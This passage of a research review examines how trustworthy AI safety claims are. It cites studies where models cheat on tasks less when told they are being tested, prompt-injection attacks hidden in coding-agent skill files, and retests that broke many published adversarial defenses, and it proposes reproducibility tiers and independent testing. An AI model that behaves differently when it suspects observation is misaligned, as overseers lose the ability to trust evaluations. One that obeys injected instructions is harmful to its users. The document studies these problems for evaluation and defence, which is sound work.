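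The nearest available estimate of s comes from a different set of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal states and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. If 43 percent also held for the sandbox scenarios, r₀ would be at most about 5.4 percent, and most of the improvement over Mythos 5 would be real. But a weakened sandbox may look much more like a test than other scenarios do. The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, suspicion changed the model's behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

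One outside experiment tried to measure how telling models about a test changes their behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2's lead was therefore 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it, so half of the larger lead came from telling the models about the test. The work took a couple of days and used the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Fable 5.2 still cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the line, which suggests that some of the improvement is real.

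Anthropic could run a similar check on its sandbox test by testing both the old model and the new one with signs of a test added and with them removed, then publishing all four rates.

### The same model in two settings

In Anthropic's own tests, prompt injections against the model as a browser agent succeeded 49.36 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29 percent with Sonnet 4.6. To test whether such resistance held elsewhere, Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, ran 140 handwritten attacks on Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in multi-step browser tasks. None succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.6 percent. Removing the safety instructions from the prompt made no difference, so the resistance came from the models' training.

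The same models did much worse as coding agents. Saban hid malicious instructions in skill files, which are documents that tell an agent how to do a task. The best attack succeeded in all 40 attempts on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. The average for Sonnet 4.6 was 33.3 percent because the other two attacks on it never worked. A test without the one successful attack would have made Sonnet 4.6 look perfectly secure in both settings.

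The two tests differed in their attacks and their methods of judging success as well as in their setting, although Saban says that only the setting differed. An agent also has more reason to obey a skill file than a stray sentence on a web page. The comparison therefore can't show why the models failed, and Saban's suggestion that developers had trained them mostly on browser attacks is plausible but unproven. The comparison does show that "Sonnet 4.6 resists prompt injection" is too broad a claim. Even the claim that it resists prompt injection in a browser may be too broad, because in a separate test, malicious text within a page's content got the models to attempt the attacker's goal in 5 of 20 cases.

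How developers connect a model to other software can also change the result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on questions about topics such as bias and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Splitting each question among several copies of a model lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. On the sycophancy questions, though, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Meta's Llama 4 gained 18.8, a difference large enough to reverse many rankings. This was partly because splitting the questions usually removed the multiple-choice options, which changed what the test measured. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

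Saban also checked whether anyone could reproduce six recent papers on attacks against such agents, most of which had reported high success rates. According to the audit, the models attacked in four of the papers were no longer available, and the exact text of those attacks was never released. But Saban's own table lists some of the models in three of those four papers as still available. The unreleased text is the bigger obstacle, because Saban had to rewrite the attacks from their descriptions, and the failure of the rewritten versions doesn't show that the originals would fail.

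Saban thinks the originals worked because a program had optimised their wording. A small trial of one automated attack also failed every time, with up to five attempts per target, so it doesn't support that explanation. The newer models may simply be harder to attack.

### What companies withhold, and a proposal for sharing it

The main reason companies give for not publishing everything is that a working jailbreak or a detailed question about weapons could help an attacker. Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details of their classifiers "to preserve system security". Another reason is that rivals could copy a company's training methods or test collections.

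*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) accepts that some evidence must stay private but argues that a claim should be treated as weaker when its evidence is private. It proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, require authors who say that an advanced model is safe enough, or that its safeguards are adequate, to list each such claim and place the evidence for it in one of three tiers.

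| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the company | Background only, not a decision to release a model |

Authors would also have to state which version of the system they tested, in what environment and with which safeguards on. They would have to say what remains uncertain, including whether the model may have recognised that it was being tested. These details would have made the limits of the sandbox and browser results much easier to see.

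The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold only some of the evidence. Anthropic has good reason not to publish the eight forbidden questions or the attacks that got answers to them, though a confidential panel could examine both. Attackers would probably not benefit from knowing how many queries each participant sent or how many participants fell below the 5 percent line, and those figures would let outsiders recalculate the vulnerability rate under a different counting rule. Commercial secrecy is also a reason to limit who sees the evidence, but it doesn't make an unchecked claim more credible.

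Because panel members might have ties to the companies or leak what they see, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose excluding company employees, requiring members to step aside if they have worked with a paper's authors in the past five years, and recording who opens the files. To the objection that companies might stop submitting papers, they reply that companies want the credibility of peer review and that refusing even a confidential check would itself be informative.

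That reply is weaker for the claims that matter most to the public. Anthropic published its sandbox results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, and system cards don't go through conference review. The confidential panel would also start with at most five papers a year.

Access to old models is another problem, because rerunning a comparison requires the baseline as well as the new system. Saban had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which two of the audited papers had attacked, but Anthropic withdrew it before the study was finished. The proposal would require authors to identify the version they tested but would not require the company to keep it available.

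## How often are improvement claims reversed, and is the record corrected?

Many of the claims described so far failed or shrank when retested, but most were claims that somebody thought worth retesting, so they can't show how often improvement claims fail in general. To find that out, researchers would have to retest a representative sample of all such claims, including the uninteresting ones.

### The retests so far

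The table lists the larger retests of defenses, most of them from earlier sections. Two retests rely on automated attackers. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defenses for image classifiers. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated attack on defenses against prompt injection.

| Retest | Number retested | How the team chose them | Number that failed | What failure meant |
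|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (2017) | 10 detectors | Published methods, from seven papers | 10 | The detector added little or no robustness, or helped only on simple images |
| Athalye and colleagues (2018) | 9 defenses | Every eligible paper at one conference | 7 | Six lost nearly all their accuracy and one lost part of it |
| Tramèr and colleagues (2020) | 13 defenses | Recent, interesting and different from one another | 13 | Accuracy fell well below the reported figure |
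| Croce and Hein (2020) | 58 tests, on models from 35 papers | Recent papers at leading conferences whose models were available | 20 | Accuracy fell by more than 10 points under a standard set of attacks |
| Nasr and colleagues (2025) | 12 defenses | Covered four approaches | 12 | An adaptive attack succeeded at least 71 percent of the time |
| Carlini and colleagues (2025) | 51 versions of defenses | Varied published defenses that the team could run | 11 | An AI agent cut accuracy to less than half its normal level |
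| *AutoDojo* (2026) | 10 defenses | Leading examples of three approaches | 4 of the 5 that had nearly stopped static attacks | The automated attack succeeded where static ones had failed |

The figures in the fourth column can't be meaningfully added together because the teams defined failure differently. One model in Croce and Hein's results had a reported robust accuracy of 46.19 percent and scored 41.47 percent on retesting. It lost less than 5 points, so it doesn't count as a failure in their row. But it would count as broken by the AutoAdvExBench standard, because 41.47 percent is less than half of its 86.11 percent accuracy on ordinary images.

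The choice of defenses matters even more. Researchers who want to demonstrate a flaw look for defenses that seem to have it. According to Carlini and colleagues, the field doesn't usually regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight or ten at once and identify a flaw the defenses share. This favors groups of defenses that look likely to fail together.

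Testers don't always choose defenses they expect to break, though. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, recalls expecting the retest of thirteen defenses to show that the field had undeniably improved. The team picked defenses that looked interesting, but such defenses often come with bold claims, which probably fail more often than modest ones.

Failed attacks also tend to go unreported, because a failure may only mean that the attack was weak. For example, *APEX* (2026), which introduces a defense for AI agents, reports that on one benchmark AutoDojo hardly did better than the original attacks. The paper therefore leaves that setting out of its adaptive tests. This was a reasonable decision, and the paper discloses it in an appendix, but anyone counting published results would miss it.

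Retesting the defenses that look weakest and publishing only the failures can badly distort the reported failure rate. Suppose 30 out of 100 defenses have a serious flaw. Researchers retest the 10 that look weakest, break 9, and publish only those 9. Readers then see 9 failures in 9 retests, although the true rate is 30 percent.

### Between 2 percent and nearly all

AutoAdvExBench provides several possible denominators for an overall reversal rate. Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers from the past ten years. A simple program narrowed these to about 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning, and a language model then picked out 1,652 that might describe defenses. The team read those that linked to code and kept 211 that were certainly defenses and differed from one another in ways that mattered to an attacker. They could get the code from only 46 of these papers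 to run. They also note that later work has shown over thirty published defenses to be ineffective.

Thirty out of 1,652 is about 2 percent, which would be the true failure rate only if every defense that nobody has broken works. The figure is also too low because the team deliberately let the language model include many papers that weren't about defenses. Thirty out of 211 is roughly 14 percent, but some of the thirty may not be among the 211. The retests of thirteen and twelve hand-picked defenses broke all of them.

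The retest of nine papers from a 2018 conference comes closest to an unselected sample, because the team took every paper that met its conditions. The team also reported that it had broken Defense-GAN only partly and adversarial training not at all. In slides for a talk about the work, Carlini (2018) challenged the audience to attack both. Seven failures out of nine is 78 percent, but if those papers were a random sample of similar ones, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 94 percent. Developers also test their defenses differently now.

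Carlini wrote or co-wrote four of the five works the team cites for the figure of over thirty broken defenses. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini reports having broken more than 30 published defenses, plus about a dozen unpublished ones. The number of known failures therefore depends heavily on how many defenses a few experts have had time to attack.

Reversal rates in medicine have clearer denominators. In 2013 Vinay Prasad and colleagues counted reversals among studies that tested established medical practice, including studies where the practice passed. This doesn't remove selection entirely, because doctors are more likely to test practices they already doubt. The survey of highly cited clinical papers described in the first section went further by choosing its 89 papers before looking for replications. It found replications of 24, and 4 of those papers did not hold up. If all 89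 had been tested, between 4 and 78 percent would have failed. That range is nearly as wide as the one for AI defenses, but it is a percentage of a known set of papers.

### How often two models change places

Most of these counts concern absolute claims, and relative claims need a different measure. Croce and Hein's results can provide one because they list both the originally reported accuracy and the accuracy under AutoAttack for 25 CIFAR-10 models, all with the same limit of 8/255 per pixel.

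The 25 models in Croce and Hein make 300 pairs. In 96 of them, or 32 percent, the model with the higher reported accuracy had the lower accuracy when retested. Five models account for 80 of these 96 reversals.

| Model | Reported accuracy | Retested accuracy | Reported rank | Retested rank | Models it seemed to beat but lost to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 36.45% | 1 | 17 | 16 |
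| Wang and Zhang, second model | 66.9% | 26.93% | 2 | 22 | 20 |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 36.64% | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| Wang and Zhang, first model | 58.6% | 29.35% | 5 | 21 | 17 |
| Kim and Wang | 57.23% | 34.22% | 8 | 19 | 13 |

Carmon and colleagues' model ranked third by its reported figure but first on retesting. It went from about 6 points behind Zhang and Xu's model to 23 points ahead.

Among the other 20 models, only 16 of 190 pairs changed places. Six of those swaps involved a model by Pang and colleagues, whose score fell from 55.0 to 43.48 percent, putting it behind the models of Qin, Engstrom, Kumari, Mao, Zhang and Mądry and their colleagues. Most of the rest were between models with similar scores. For example, a model by Hendrycks and colleagues reportedly beat one by Alayrac and colleagues by 1.1 points but lost by 1.1 points on retesting. So a reader could rely fairly well on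 the reported order, apart from a few models whose scores were badly wrong, though those models filled four of the top five places.

Some models looked worse than their rivals because they had been tested more carefully. Qin and colleagues reported 52.81 percent accuracy under an unusually compute-intensive attack with 180 restarts, and retesting with AutoAttack gave 52.84 percent. Their model rose from 13th by reported accuracy to 5th on retesting, because most of the models above it had originally faced weaker attacks.

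Many of the 300 pairs are comparisons that a reader could make between two papers, not claims that anyone published. Comparisons with the standard baseline, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, are a better guide to improvement claims. Of the other 24 models, 16 beat the baseline by the reported figures, but 7 of those 16 (44 percent) did not beat it on retesting.

This is probably the best available estimate for relative claims, but it covers only one threat model and papers published by 2020. Some developers didn't reply to Croce and Hein or couldn't supply a model, and their defenses may have been better or worse than the rest. Attacks stronger than AutoAttack might also reverse more of the claims. The surviving improvements may not all come from better techniques, since Croce and Hein credit part of the field's progress to extra training data.

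### Could automated tests give a fair rate?

An AI agent could attack every defense on a list, so nobody would have to choose promising targets. In AutoAdvExBench, each agent tried to get a defense running, then obtain a usable gradient, and finally run a one-step attack and a many-step one. In the first version of the study, in March 2025, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 versions of real defenses, which the team reports as 21 percent. In the conference version that July, Carlini and colleagues reported 30 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 37 percent for several agents combined.

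Even the 37 percent mostly measures what the agents could do. The combined agents broke 87 percent of a separate set of defenses that teachers had rewritten as simple exercises, so untidy research code was probably a large obstacle. The agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a usable gradient for only 22 of the 51 defenses, so it never properly attacked the other 29. It broke half of the 22. No agent in the first version broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the programming library TensorFlow.

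Researchers could correct for this by checking how often an agent breaks defenses that experts have already broken:

estimated failure rate = share of all defenses the agent breaks / share of known failures the agent breaks

If an agent broke 37 percent of all defenses and 60 percent of the known failures, the estimate would be about 62 percent. The formula assumes that known failures are as hard to break as undiscovered ones, but they may well be easier. An agent may also have learned the published attacks in training. That seemed a minor problem in 2025, since giving the agents the attack papers didn't help them much, but more capable agents might make better use of them.

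The list of defenses would also need to be representative. Carlini and colleagues included only a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the others. That makes sense for testing agents, but adversarial training is the approach most likely to hold up, so leaving out most of its variants would make published defenses look worse than they are. They also warn that they sometimes used simplified versions of defenses or poor settings, so a successful attack in their benchmark doesn't conclusively refute the original claim.

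Those scores are more than a year old, and agents have since improved at this kind of work. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods on tests of jailbreaks and prompt injections. The paper presents such agents as a step towards fully automated adaptive testing of defenses.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that success is less clearly defined for language models than for image classifiers, so an unselected rate will still be harder to get for language models. Automated attacks may work on one model and not another, as APEX's developers found with AutoDojo. A defense that survives such an attack may therefore be strong, or the attack may work poorly on that model. AutoDojo's own result is more informative because the same attack broke four defenses and failed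 against a fifth, Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take.

### What happens after a refutation

People who invent a technique often accept a refutation of it, as most did after the retest of thirteen defenses. But someone who reads only the original paper won't see a concession made in a private reply or in a sentence of a later paper.

Inventors sometimes respond to a successful attack by trying to repair the defense. Sabre, presented at a leading security conference in 2024, cleans up an image before classifying it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports an attack that succeeded against it every time. Sabre's inventors then changed the code and added components that their paper had not described. The critique covers three of these changes and finds that each contained a bug that invalidated its results. Correcting for the bugs took one added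 function call, one disabled line of code, and one changed sign, respectively.

Repairing a defense is legitimate, but it makes the record hard to follow. The code no longer matches the defense described in the conference paper, so readers can't easily tell which version a reported score belongs to. Critics also have to keep testing new versions, because any version they haven't tested will look unrefuted.

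Researchers also keep using refuted techniques. RMU, for example, is still a baseline for unlearning. This can be sensible, since a weak method can still be a useful comparison. But when later papers copy a refuted technique's original score, they can make a real improvement harder to publish. If a new CIFAR-10 defense had a true robust accuracy of 55 percent, it would look worse than Zhang and Xu's model, which was reported at 68.7 percent, even though it would beat that model's retested score by about 19 points.

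Even retraction doesn't reliably stop researchers from citing a paper. Systematic reviews have cited retracted papers, for example, and some of these reviews were used to test the citation index scite. Retraction is also harsh on a team that honestly reported the results of a weak attack. A leaderboard such as RobustBench works better, because its organisers can replace a score when somebody submits a stronger attack. But RobustBench covers only a few standard tasks, and most safety claims have no comparable leaderboard.

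### Why weak tests get published

One of the three causes given in Carlini's 2020 essay is that testing a defense properly is hard, especially for people trained to build models rather than attack them. Several of the thirteen papers included long but incorrect arguments that their defenses avoided the mistake, well known by then, of merely obstructing the attack's search. Standard tests also give developers little help in finding unfamiliar weaknesses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 170 covered only known risks with triggers chosen in advance.

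Another cause is a shortage of qualified reviewers. Carlini estimates that researchers submitted between 50 and 100 defenses to each of the three main machine learning conferences around that time. Suppose a conference receives 75 defenses, assigns three reviewers to each, and only a third of its reviewers can recognise a weak attack. About 22 of the papers would then have no such reviewer, and some of those would get accepted by luck.

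The third cause is incentives. A researcher who has spent six months building a defense gains nothing by breaking it, since conferences rarely accept negative results. Carlini thinks people test badly unintentionally, because they have limited time and nobody requires them to spend it on the work most likely to ruin their paper. *Paper highlight*, a blog post about methods for protecting privacy in machine learning, describes much the same situation and adds that people who believe in their defense find it hard to think like an attacker.

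### What might help

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for research that makes safety claims. The principles include at least one independent and hostile test of any major claim, a public way to report errors, and career credit for people who find flaws. More of the requirements would apply as the stakes rise, from a few for early exploratory work to all of them for a claim used to justify releasing a system. The code would cover safety research generally, whereas the conference proposal in the last section concerns advanced models.

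Navaie's evidence that independent checks are rare comes from a pilot study of ten papers. None of them cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent, and Navaie classified the papers alone. The study also misses later replications, because a paper can't cite work done after its publication. The pilot does suggest that retesting is more common in some fields than others. All four papers on robustness and adversarial testing reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none of the six on preference training and interpretability did.

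Better reporting would do little to make testing easier. In Navaie's scoring scheme, a paper gets full marks for adversarial testing if it states a threat model, tests systematically, reports successes and failures clearly, and shares its materials. A team could do all of that with an attack too weak to test the defense properly. Independent testing is more promising, because an outsider doesn't need the defense to work.

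Finding enough outside testers is difficult. At the submission rates Carlini describes, three conferences would need 150 to 300 independent tests for each round of papers, several times the number of defenses Carlini has broken. Agents could do some of the routine work. The AutoAdvExBench agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so a conference could afford to run one on every submission and save its experts for the defenses it fails to break.

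Sharing code in a form that keeps working would help both people and agents retest claims. Carlini and colleagues could not run the code from 165 of the 211 papers they examined, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. Under Navaie's code, researchers should specify fixed software versions and describe the environment the software needs. This is tedious but takes little effort, and without it others may be unable to rerun the code to retest a claim.

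Credit for finding flaws would make retesting a better use of a researcher's time. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that benchmarks accept outside attacks and name the people who submit them. But rewarding critics doesn't change inventors' incentives. Carlini addresses those more directly by suggesting that conferences accept careful defenses that work only under a restricted threat model. An inventor who discovered where a defense fails could then publish it with a narrower claim instead of losing six months' work.

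A public error report is useful when the inventors agree that something is wrong. An errata policy run by the inventors won't settle a dispute like the one over Sabre, because somebody else has to decide which version and result the record should show.

Teams could make failed attacks more visible by publishing their plans before testing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test of defenses such as Progent and CaMeL and explains in advance how to interpret the result. Withstanding strong attacks designed for them would make these defenses a real advance on earlier ones, while failure would mean the field had repeated its old mistake. If no result appears, readers who have seen the plan can ask what happened.

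Navaie also suggests choosing some papers for independent verification by lottery, mainly to stop people from gaming the code. A lottery would also give a failure rate for an unselected sample. If organisers drew 50 defenses at random and 25 failed, the true rate would probably lie between 37 and 63 percent, a much narrower range than 2 percent to nearly all. This would work only if the organisers published every result, including those for defenses that nobody broke.
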